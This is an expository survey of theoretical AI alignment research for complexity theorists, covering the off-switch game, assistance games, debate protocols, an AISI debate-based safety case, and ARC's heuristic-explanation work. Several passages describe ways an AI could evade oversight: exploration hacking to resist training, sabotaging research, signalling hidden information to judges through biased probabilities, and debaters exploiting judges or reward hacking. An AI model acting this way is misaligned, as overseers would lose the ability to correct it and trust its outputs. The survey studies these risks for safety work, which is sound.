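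Further evidence may correct such a mistake, but only if the robot's model allows for the right answer. A robot that assigns probability 0 to a type of harm will keep doing so whatever it observes. As a robot becomes more confident that its actions are good, it also has less reason to defer, which is reasonable if the confidence is justified but dangerous if the model is wrong.

The off-switch game has a bound similar to the one for approximate quantum gates, but it multiplies the error in the robot's belief by the size of the possible loss. Suppose an action is worth +10, except that one time in 1,000 it causes a loss of a million, and the robot believes this loss is impossible. The robot's belief is off by only 0.001. But if the human errs even 1% of the time, the robot will prefer to act, with a true average loss of about 990, compared with about 0.1 if it had deferred. Results about assistance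 games therefore still hold after small changes of detail only when the possible losses are limited.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the value of the robot's action as a random draw from a probability distribution and gives the robot its own beliefs about that value. The mathematics can describe this setup exactly, but it cannot supply a distribution that covers everything people care about.

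### How long agreement takes

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, points out that assistance games also assume the human and the robot share a prior, the probabilities they hold before seeing any evidence. He asks how much they need to communicate without this assumption.

He started from the economist Robert Aumann's theorem that two rational people with the same prior cannot knowingly hold different estimates of the same quantity. Aaronson had worked out how long it takes them to agree. Suppose Alice and a robot, Rob, are estimating how well a plan would work, on a scale from 0 to 1. Alice states her estimate. Rob rules out every situation in which she would have said something else, then replies with his new estimate. Alice does the same, and they keep taking turns.

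Aaronson proved that, with a shared prior, about 1/(δε²) messages are enough to bring estimates within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 2,000 messages, ignoring a constant factor. The number does not depend on how many situations are possible.

Nayebi's method works without a shared prior, but it needs about D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of possible situations. With the same ε and δ, the second term is 40,000. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe the situation, D is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and the conversation would never finish. For M tasks and N people or AI systems, the bound is about

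MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

Doubling the number of participants multiplies the second term by 128.

These formulas show how many messages are enough, but a better method might need fewer. Nayebi also proved a lower bound, which shows that no method can avoid the slowdown when the number of tasks or participants is exponentially large. Both results assume that participants have unlimited computing power. With limited computing power and noisy messages, agreement is still possible, but his bounds grow exponentially in the number of situations, tasks and participants.

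An outsider can do this kind of work with a mathematical model of alignment. The definitions are exact, other theorists can check the proofs, and the results apply to many kinds of AI system. But the results concern the hardest cases, and Nayebi also looks for conditions under which agreement is easier. People's goals usually have a structure that rules out most of the possibilities. His criterion also requires only that the estimates match, so Alice and Rob would meet it even if they agreed on a wrong estimate.

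### Training an assistant in Minecraft

Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, such as which kind of gemstone to collect. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger game, based on the video game Minecraft, in which a person and an assistant build a house out of blocks. The goal θ is the finished house, and only the person sees the plan for it. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Each block placed or removed correctly adds 1 point, and each mistake subtracts 1.

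The first attempt used PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error. It failed because even a sensible guess about the house is often wrong, and because the shared reward also depends on what the person does. Early in training, the clearest pattern in the reward was that placing or removing blocks tended to lose points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. One neural network predicts the person's next actions and the rewards, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible plans. The researchers tested the assistants with a simulated person, trained to imitate human players, on houses that had not appeared in training:

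| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The simulated person did about a fifth less work and completed more of the house. In a separate study, real players also needed significantly fewer actions with an assistant trained this way than without one. They rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human and considerably more helpful than an assistant trained to imitate people. The assistant trained this way could also learn from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the player removed a single block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

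The assistant could handle 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals because it never had to distinguish between all of them. Houses have walls and roofs, so one corrected block can rule out an enormous number of plans. The assistant had also trained on houses from the same collection as the test houses, which gave it a nearly correct prior.

Laidlaw and colleagues hope to replace RLHF with assistance games in the training of language models. They stress that this requires an accurate model of how people behave, since an assistant that misunderstands how people communicate may work badly with them. Training also requires examples of goals. In Minecraft, the training program had the finished house as a reference and could score every block exactly. A complete set of tests provides a similar reference for a programming task, but someone who asks for advice about a career or a medical decision cannot supply one.

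## Debate between AI systems as a model in complexity theory

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, a judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI system, and doesn't have to know the answer in advance. Debate is a proposal for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for the supervisor to judge directly. Unlike an assistance game, it does not require examples of people's goals.

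*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a program. A second system claims that one function in the change returns a wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, and the second objects to a step that calls a code library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. A person can quickly check which version the company runs without understanding the rest of the change.

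### The judge, the debaters and the human oracle

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) turned this idea into a model in complexity theory. The judge is the polynomial-time checker of an interactive proof, and the debaters, Alice and Bob, are the powerful provers.

Later versions of the model divide the judge's work between an ordinary program, which stands for written instructions, and an oracle, which stands for human judgement. Like the sealed box in the query model, the oracle answers questions in a single step. The program sends it a small question and gets back yes or no.

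| In the model | In practice |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no problem | A question people want answered |
| Program | Instructions for reaching the answer |
| Oracle | A person's judgement on one small question |
| Provers | The AI systems in training |
| Best possible play | The result of completely successful training |

The model leaves out neural networks and training data, so a complexity theorist can work on it without knowing about either. It also partly answers Aaronson's objection that nobody has stated the goal of alignment mathematically. It assumes that the right answer to a hard question follows from many small human judgements. The oracle supplies these one at a time, so the model does not have to define a good answer.

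### Why perfect play reaches PSPACE

A judge working alone can solve problems in P. If an AI system supplies a proof for the judge to check, the judge can solve problems in NP. With two debaters, the judge can also settle whether Alice has a move that no reply from Bob can refute. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" to the claim. A short example is:

There is an a such that, for every b, there is a c for which (a OR b) = 1 and c ≠ b.

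Alice says this is true and Bob says it is false. Alice chooses a, then Bob chooses b, then Alice chooses c, each 0 or 1. If Alice starts with a = 0, Bob wins by choosing b = 0. If she starts with a = 1, the first condition holds whatever Bob does, and she can then choose c opposite to b. So the claim is true, and Alice wins if she plays well. If she had to choose c before b, the claim would be false, because Bob could copy her choice. In both cases, the judge only has to substitute three numbers into the formula.

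A formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments, but a debate about it takes only 100 moves. A computer can rewrite any problem in PSPACE as a formula of this kind in polynomial time, so every such problem has a polynomial-time judge under whom perfect play gives the right answer. Debate cannot solve anything beyond PSPACE under these rules, because deciding who wins such a game is a problem in PSPACE. Complexity theorists already had the tools to analyze such games, because Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer had studied the same kind of alternation in 1981.

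For a less abstract example, suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to split her claim into a count for the numbers below 50 and a count for the rest. The judge checks that the two counts add up to 26, so at least one must be wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. For numbers of 100 bits, this takes about 100 splits.

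Cross-examination lets a debater question a separate copy of the opponent, which has not seen the rest of the debate and so cannot adjust its answers to match. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), this raises the limit of what debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

### Debaters with limited computing power

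In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which of Alice's counts is wrong, and finding out could take an enormous computation for 100-bit numbers. For some problems in PSPACE, every known strategy takes exponential time, so nobody can build the debaters that the 2018 theorem describes.

In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which honest debaters need only polynomial time and the judge needs few human judgements. The simplest version asks Alice to write out every step of her argument, and Bob to point to one step that is wrong. Human judgements can vary, however, so the full version works with probabilities. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set it out as follows:

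1. Alice states the probability that the next step of the computation gives a 1.
2. The two sides each contribute a random number. The combined number decides whether the step gives 0 or 1, using Alice's probability, so neither side can fix the result alone.
3. Bob either accepts the step or stops the debate and says that Alice's probability was wrong.
4. If Bob stops the debate, the judge estimates the probability for that one step by repeated sampling. Bob wins if Alice's figure is too far off, and otherwise Alice wins.
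5. If Bob never objects, the last step gives the answer.

The number of samples depends on K, which measures how strongly small errors in individual steps affect the final answer, but not on the length of the computation, so theorists can treat it as a constant. For K = 1, however, the published formula gives at least 19 million samples. If the disputed step is a human judgement, each sample requires asking a person again. The proof was probably not designed to make this number small, but as with factoring, a good complexity result can still involve an impractically large constant.

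Alice also has to write out the whole argument in a form people could judge. In the programming example, she would have to document why every piece of the code works, including the parts that Bob never questions. Splitting a claim repeatedly, as in the prime-counting debate, avoids this because the debaters expand only the part in dispute.

### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

A dishonest debater can split a false claim into parts so that neither side can tell which part is false. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020 after it appeared in experiments with people.

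For example, Alice might claim that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and says of each that it contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these ten statements is false, but not which one. If he guesses, he has about a one in ten chance of being right, and Alice then divides the range he chose in the same way. It takes about 300 rounds to reach a single number, so Bob almost certainly ends up in a range where Alice's statement is true, and she wins even though both debaters know she is wrong.

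### Prover-estimator debate

The protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published in 2025 lets Bob express doubt without locating the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits claims into parts. Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities to them. Leaving out some details, it works like this:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the claim into q parts and says whether Bob's probability for the whole claim was too high, too low or about right.
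3. Bob states probabilities for the parts, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. If these imply a different probability for the whole claim, Alice gains points for having predicted the direction of the difference. She loses points if she predicted the wrong direction. Bob's score is always the opposite of hers.
5. Alice chooses one part, and the debate continues with that part as the new claim.
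6. After d rounds of splitting, a human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities in the last comparison.

In the example with ten ranges, Bob can say that exactly one of Alice's statements is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives the whole claim no chance of being true but each part a 90% chance. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she repeats the trick, the error falls to about 0.01. Alice gets few points because she can't show a large mistake.

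An honest Alice has a harder task, because Bob can cast doubt on a sound argument by doubting each part slightly. If a conclusion needs all ten of its parts to be right, and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could be wrong up to half the time. The protocol therefore needs a condition called stability. A split is ρ-stable if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε. The split in this example has ρ = 10.

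A conclusion based on a majority of the evidence is more stable. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. At least ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion. If each is wrong with probability ε, then 40ε of them are wrong on average, so the chance that ten or more are wrong is at most 4ε. This split has ρ = 4, even though it has 60 parts.

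The main theorem gives two guarantees. First, if Alice knows the answers to all the parts and uses stable splits, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, this is 1/256. Second, for any strategy Alice uses, even a dishonest one, there is a Bob, larger than Alice by a limited factor, who keeps her average in this example to about 1/256 times the fraction of questions she answers correctly. If she is right 60% of the time, she earns at most 0.6/256 plus a small error. This limit holds even if her splits are unstable, so the protocol does not reward obfuscation, though it may reject a sound argument.

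A second theorem describes the result of successful training. If Alice chooses the strategy that does best against Bob's best reply, she answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, or more than 95% for ε = 0.01. At that value of ε, the theorem requires suitable splits for all but about one question in 25,600.

Bob's size is the weak point, because the bound on it includes a factor of 2³ᑫ. This factor is about 33,000 for five parts, a billion for ten, and 10⁵⁴ for a direct vote among 60 studies. The proof also needs the true answers to construct Bob, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical way to find one.

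The 2025 version had an error in its definition of stability. Lijie Chen of Berkeley, and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin, found and corrected it, and joined as co-authors on the July 2026 version. A grant to Aaronson supported Li. Researchers who had not designed the protocol could therefore find a mistake in the definitions and repair the theorem, as they could with a result about quantum circuits.

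### A simpler protocol and a matching limit

Li, Xun and Chen then worked with Brown-Cohen on a replacement. They noticed that stability is the same as fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from query complexity related to the sensitivity in Huang's theorem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses this link to remove the probabilities from the protocol. Alice splits her claim into parts and states whether each part is true. Bob can then either show that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in the parts, in which case Alice loses, or choose one part and continue the debate there.

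If Alice is lying when she says that most of the 60 studies support her, at least ten of the 40 she counts must be false claims of support. Bob can check one of the 40 at random and has at least a one in four chance of finding a false claim. But if she says that 50 out of 99 studies support her, a single false claim would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He can therefore object that her argument is too sensitive to a single error.

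Bob follows a lie through d rounds with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, this bound is 1 in 64, so about 300 debates give him a 99% chance of exposing the lie. With 60 parts at each level, checking everything would take 216,000 judgements.

This protocol handles the same problems as prover-estimator debate but has stronger guarantees. It works for each individual question, not just on average. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier.

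Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can find a false part with fewer than about ρᵈ queries. This resembles the square-root limit on quantum search, which a faster method can beat only by using the circuit's internal structure. A debate protocol that needs fewer queries would similarly have to use some knowledge of how people judge, which theorists have so far left out.

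### How much the judge has to read

Human time is limited, so it also matters how much of a debate a person must read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits that the judge inspects and ignores the length of the debate.

Suppose the debate is about the output of a Boolean circuit with a million gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob points to one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes 20 bits, and then the values of that gate and its two inputs, which take three more. In general, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits for a circuit of s gates.

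The number of bits the judge must read grows at least logarithmically with the number of input bits that can affect the answer. A procedure that reads ℓ bits, choosing each one after seeing the last, can depend on at most 2^ℓ different bits. If every one of a million input bits can affect the answer, the judge therefore has to read at least 20. The problems in PSPACE/poly, a version of PSPACE that allows extra fixed information for each input length n, are exactly those for which the judge needs a number of bits proportional to log n.

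The result also gives complexity theorists a reason to study debate for its own sake. If someone proved that the judge must read at least log₂ n + 6 bits to decide a problem in NP, that problem would need circuits of at least 8n gates. The best proven lower bound for an explicit problem is about 5n. However, this model again gives the debaters unlimited computing power and assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. The 23 bits limit how much the judge reads, but do not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

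### Problems an outsider could start on

AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists open problems about debate, including these:

- **Bob's size.** Can someone remove a factor from the bound on the estimator in prover-estimator debate, or prove that the factor is necessary? A theorist can start on this from the published definitions alone.
- **Error correction for arguments.** Can debaters turn an unstable argument into a stable one by adding independent evidence, much as quantum error correction copes with unreliable gates? The difficulty is that ten reports may look independent but all rely on the same mistaken source.
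- **Honesty.** Existing theorems guarantee correct answers only when a suitable argument exists. Can someone define a weaker property under which an AI system gives its best guess on other questions? AISI suggests requiring that no small circuit built from the debaters can tell right answers from wrong ones much better than chance.

The first problem is the closest to a textbook exercise. The other two still require the researcher to choose part of the definition, so anyone working on them would probably need advice from people who train AI systems.

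### Learning to debate

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that PSPACE is the wrong thing to study, because training may never find a winning strategy even if one exists. They also doubt that advanced AI systems will solve the hardest problems in PSPACE, or even in NP. They expect these systems to outperform people mainly by having learned facts about the world that people have not.

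In Lechner and colleagues' model, the debaters do not know how the judge decides. They face one question after another, see only the judge's verdicts, and try to answer correctly more often. The researchers found cases where opposing debaters never learn the right answers, but cooperating ones learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

The analysis also covers mistaken verdicts. For any d above 1, there are problems where the best learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge errs k times. With d = 10 and k = 100, that is about 1,000 mistakes, ignoring constant factors. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, 100 wrong labels on a problem of similar difficulty would lead to roughly 140 mistakes.

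This is a serious gap in the earlier theory, because most proofs about debate assume the players already have good strategies. But cooperation is a poor substitute in the case that worries alignment researchers, because the debaters in this model share the goal of finding the truth, and debate is meant for systems that may not have that goal.

### What an honest debater can leak

Holland and colleagues raise a different problem, which remains even if the judge always reaches the right verdict. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice loses only if her stated probability is wrong by more than a set tolerance. She can therefore state probabilities slightly too high to signal one thing and slightly too low to signal another. She could use these signals to influence the judge's beliefs about an unrelated matter or to pass on hidden information.

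Each signal is weak, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. When the bias is small, doubling it roughly quadruples the information. Bob can also check several rounds together and object if Alice's errors persistently point the same way. This check requires more work from the judge and stops only this kind of leak. Alice could still choose which true arguments to present, and in what order.

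The theorem about doubly-efficient debate still holds despite this objection, because it guarantees only a correct verdict. A company that wanted to rely on the whole conversation would need a further guarantee.

### Judges who make the same mistake

A majority vote makes human judges more reliable if their errors are independent, as it does for repeated quantum computations. But if a misleading argument fools two-thirds of people, the majority of 101 judges will almost always be wrong. AISI warns that human biases are strongly correlated across judges and over time. Training makes the problem worse because it rewards debaters for finding arguments that exploit the judge.

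*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the formal results assume an algorithm carries out the checks correctly. It studies a person checking a single AI system, and sets separate bounds on how often a correctly performed check would miss a false claim and how often the person performs the check wrongly. This makes the assumption explicit, but someone still has to measure both rates for each use.

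Other proposals would change the protocol. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that people may be unable to distinguish the truth from a sophisticated lie once both are too complex for them. It proposes that AI systems resolve their disagreements through a process like mediation. Another suggestion is to use a jury of varied judges, which helps only if they do not share a bias.

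### A safety case built on debate

The AISI paper *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) examines what the theorems would add in practice through the example of a hypothetical AI company that uses an AI system for its own research. The danger is that the system sabotages the research, for example by inventing results. The sketch's four claims concern training, correct answers, behaviour after release and tolerance of mistakes.

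The company runs two copies of the system. One answers researchers' questions but cannot run code. The other does experiments in a data centre with no outside connection. It might work for 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and then send back something like a research paper before the company resets it.

Theorems about debate show only that good play leads to mostly correct answers. To show that training produces good play, the company would also have to rule out exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying some successful strategies so that training does not reinforce them. Nobody yet knows how to rule it out with certainty. The company would keep training the system during use to prevent its error rate from gradually rising.

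The last claim holds only in settings where the harm from one bad decision, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next round of training, is small. Buhl and colleagues therefore leave out settings where one error could be catastrophic, though they offer some early ideas about them. They do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument from their sketch.

### Experiments with people and models

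Early experiments gave mixed results. Debate often helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. When they had no such advantage, debate did not significantly outperform asking a weak AI judge the question directly. Training debaters against each other improved the judge's accuracy by about 4%, according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*.

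In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) measure an oversight mechanism by how much better a system scores when it argues for the right answer than for the wrong one. They argue that the judge's accuracy is the wrong measure because, if today's AI systems usually tell the truth, a judge who believes everything they say will be accurate but will give them no reason to stay truthful. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the judge gives the system's answer. If that probability is 0.8 for a truthful system and 0.6 for a lying one, their scores differ by about 0.29.

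The researchers tested this on 100 school mathematics problems, with the small model GPT-4o mini as judge. Some debaters had a calculator, but the judge did not. Debate favoured truth more than any other method tested. Consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions, did worse than letting the judge decide alone. However, the researchers told the systems when to lie, so the test relies on the assumption that lying on instruction resembles deliberate deception.

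Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger test with 507 people over five experiments. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements, with three turns each of up to 100 words. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate:

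| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| One person, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| One person, debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Group of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |

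In a study by Carro and colleagues, debate helped individual judges, but their accuracy ended only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. The study recruited about half its judges from people who held a mistaken general belief about the topic, which made the task harder. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to related questions, but their data do not establish this. The p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if debate had no effect, was 1.0.

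Results varied more for the AI judges, and in most settings they did not improve as people did. Using larger groups of AI judges did not significantly help. In groups of similar AI judges, those that started in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those that started in a wrong minority corrected theirs. The stronger AI judges could already answer most of the questions, so they are a poor stand-in for a supervisor who knows much less than the debaters.

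The skill gap between judge and debater also affects how well debate works. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises 2025 tests of four oversight games. For a given gap, debate had the highest success rate, but the rates for all four games fell as the supervised system became stronger.

### From experiments to training

These tests mostly used debate to help a judge answer questions, while the theory concerns training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes experiments closer to the original proposal. One AI player solves a problem, another criticises the solution, the first replies, and an AI judge decides. Carro and colleagues call their results the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly. They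 also cite 2026 work by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production. Companies do not publish all their training methods, so some may use such protocols privately. The closest public example that Li and colleagues mention is Shao and colleagues' large-scale mathematics training in 2025, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

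## Explaining a neural network as a problem about circuits

The theory of debate describes AI systems by their moves and leaves out what happens inside them. A neural network is a kind of circuit, and its developer can inspect every number in it. Researchers call its gates neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights fixed during training, adds the results and applies a simple activation function to the total. One common choice, ReLU, replaces negative totals with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. A theorist can ignore the training data and ask what the trained circuit's description reveals about its behaviour.

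### Why no fast method works for every network

Safety often depends on whether any input produces a dangerous output. Aaronson (2025) points out that deciding this is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would solve every problem in NP quickly. This is because neurons can imitate logic gates. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, so one neuron computes AND. Since 1 − a gives NOT, a network can imitate any Boolean circuit. A fast method for checking networks would therefore decide whether any input makes a given Boolean circuit output 1.

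Cryptography adds another barrier to explaining a neural network. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview by one of its researchers, most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond what running it would. A neural network could be scrambled in the same way.

Both barriers concern the worst case. Chip designers routinely check large circuits using software that solves NP-hard problems, which works because real circuits are rarely the hardest cases. Trained networks may also be easier than the worst case, but nobody has proved this.

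### Arguments that new information can overturn

A proof about a large network may be too long for anyone to find. The Alignment Research Center therefore studies heuristic arguments, which a computer can check but which new information can overturn. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the idea in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). The basic step in such an argument is to treat two events as independent until someone points out a connection.

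The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of an AI system that causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this directly would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs, but measuring the three conditions separately takes about 3 million. If someone then shows that the first two conditions always occur together, the estimate rises to 10⁻¹².

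### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

Heuristic arguments would be of little use if networks often did surprising things for no reason. Timothy Gowers has proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the digits of π, but if 3 made up 11% of them, mathematicians would expect an explanation.

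Aaronson describes a version for neural networks, which he credits to Christiano. In this version, a network with random weights has 2n input bits and n output numbers. Each output is negative about half the time, so a given input makes all n outputs negative with probability 1/2ⁿ. There are 2²ⁿ inputs, so about 2ⁿ of them should make every output negative. For n = 10, that is about 1,000 inputs out of a million.

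Here, an all-negative output represents a catastrophe. If different inputs behave independently, the chance that a random network with n = 10 has no catastrophic input is below 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴, so a network with none needs an explanation. Showing that a network is safe seems to require checking all 2²ⁿ inputs, although a single catastrophic input is enough to show that it is unsafe. Christiano conjectures that a short, quickly checkable explanation exists if we accept 99% confidence instead of certainty.

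Neyman's formal version, in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, replaces the network with a reversible circuit on 3n bits. The surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The arithmetic is the same, since 2²ⁿ inputs end in n zeros and each has a 1/2ⁿ chance of giving such an output. The conjecture is that some polynomial-time checker, given a circuit and a proposed explanation, meets two conditions:

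- For every circuit with the property, there is an explanation of polynomial length that the checker accepts.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, the checker rejects every explanation.

A circuit that flips every bit has the property, because an input ending in zeros gives an output ending in ones. An explanation needs to include only this reason.

The centre first tried ordinary circuits with one output bit, and the surprising property was that the output is always 1. But this isn't surprising, because deep random circuits mostly compute a constant. A checker could also do without an explanation by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Reversible circuits avoid the first problem because different inputs always give different outputs. Sampling doesn't help with reversible circuits either, because for large n a few random inputs are unlikely to include one that violates the property,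 even when many exist.

The checker must be allowed some mistakes, because the existence of one that made none would imply NP = coNP, which few complexity theorists believe. Any Boolean circuit with n input bits can be turned into a reversible circuit that flips its last n bits if the Boolean circuit outputs 0 on the first n bits, and otherwise changes nothing. This reversible circuit has the surprising property exactly when the Boolean circuit never outputs 1. A checker that made no mistakes would therefore provide a short proof for every Boolean circuit that never outputs 1.

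### Reasons for doubt, and progress since 2025

Aaronson is sceptical, suspecting that networks that meet such an unlikely condition may usually do so for inscrutable reasons. The Alignment Research Center also concedes that some checker might satisfy the conjecture even though its explanations describe no real structure. The conjecture would then be true but would not help anyone understand a network.

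AISI lists proving the conjecture among its open problems for theorists. But the centre thinks the conjecture, if true, probably cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. A more realistic project would be to propose a particular checker and invite others to break it. The conjecture remains open, though a 2025 forum post, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, shows that under an extra assumption it implies stronger versions of itself.

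Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) made progress on asking the question about neural networks instead of reversible circuits. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, they worked out which random networks behave enough like random functions. Suppose two inputs have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. In a very wide random ReLU network, their correlation is about 0.61 after one layer and 0.68 after two. The correlation approaches 1 with depth, so a deep network gives almost the same output for every input. It is then unsurprising if no input gives an all-negative output.

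This happens because ReLU never outputs a negative number. For inputs that follow a standard bell curve, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and this shared average makes even unrelated inputs look alike. Subtracting 0.40 from every ReLU output removes this average, and the correlation then falls from 0.5 to 0.43 and then to 0.36. Dunbar and Aaronson proved that the correlation fades to 0 exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has an average of 0. Their result applies to networks that are exponentially wider than they are deep, and it doesn't answer Christiano's question.

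### Estimating rare failures without sampling

One can ask how often a particular network fails even without a general theory of explanation. A network that fails on one input in a billion has a 99.9% chance of passing all of a million random tests. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center set a goal of matching or beating random sampling by analysing the network's structure. Its "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that this is always possible in the same running time as sampling, given a suitable explanation about as long as the network's description.

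The method must be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it never assumes untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a simple structural argument gives an estimate of 0 for a circuit's average output, but the circuit outputs 1 on all hundred inputs someone tries. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic method with no further explanation gives 100/2ⁿ, because it counts only the inputs it has checked. This caution is sensible for a system that may behave well only when tested, though it seems perverse for an ordinary circuit. The centre has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so part of the principle is still a matter of judgement.

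The best results so far concern random networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates a network's average output when its inputs follow a bell curve. This is easy for a single neuron. If a neuron has two independent inputs that follow a standard bell curve, with weights 3/5 and 4/5, their weighted sum follows the same curve because 9/25 + 16/25 = 1. The average ReLU output is therefore 1/√(2π). Estimating this average to within about 1% by sampling would take around 21,000 samples.

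Later layers are harder because their inputs are correlated and no longer follow a bell curve exactly. Wu and colleagues describe each layer by its neurons' averages, variances and correlations, and add statistics for groups of three or four neurons when they need more accuracy. They use the weights to calculate each layer's statistics from those of the layer before. They proved that the method can reach a given small error about n times faster than sampling, ignoring constant factors, for a network with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU.

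With 256 neurons per layer and the same amount of arithmetic, the best versions reduced the mean squared error by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last activation function so that it gave 1 if its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which made the average output a small probability. They compared their method with 5,695 random samples, which took a similar amount of arithmetic:

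| True probability | Sampling | Method of Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 1 in 5,700 | Worse than guessing 0 | Better than sampling |
| About 1 in 570,000 | Worse than guessing 0 | Relative error under 30% |
| About 1 in 57 million | Worse than guessing 0 | Advantage over simple alternatives nearly gone |

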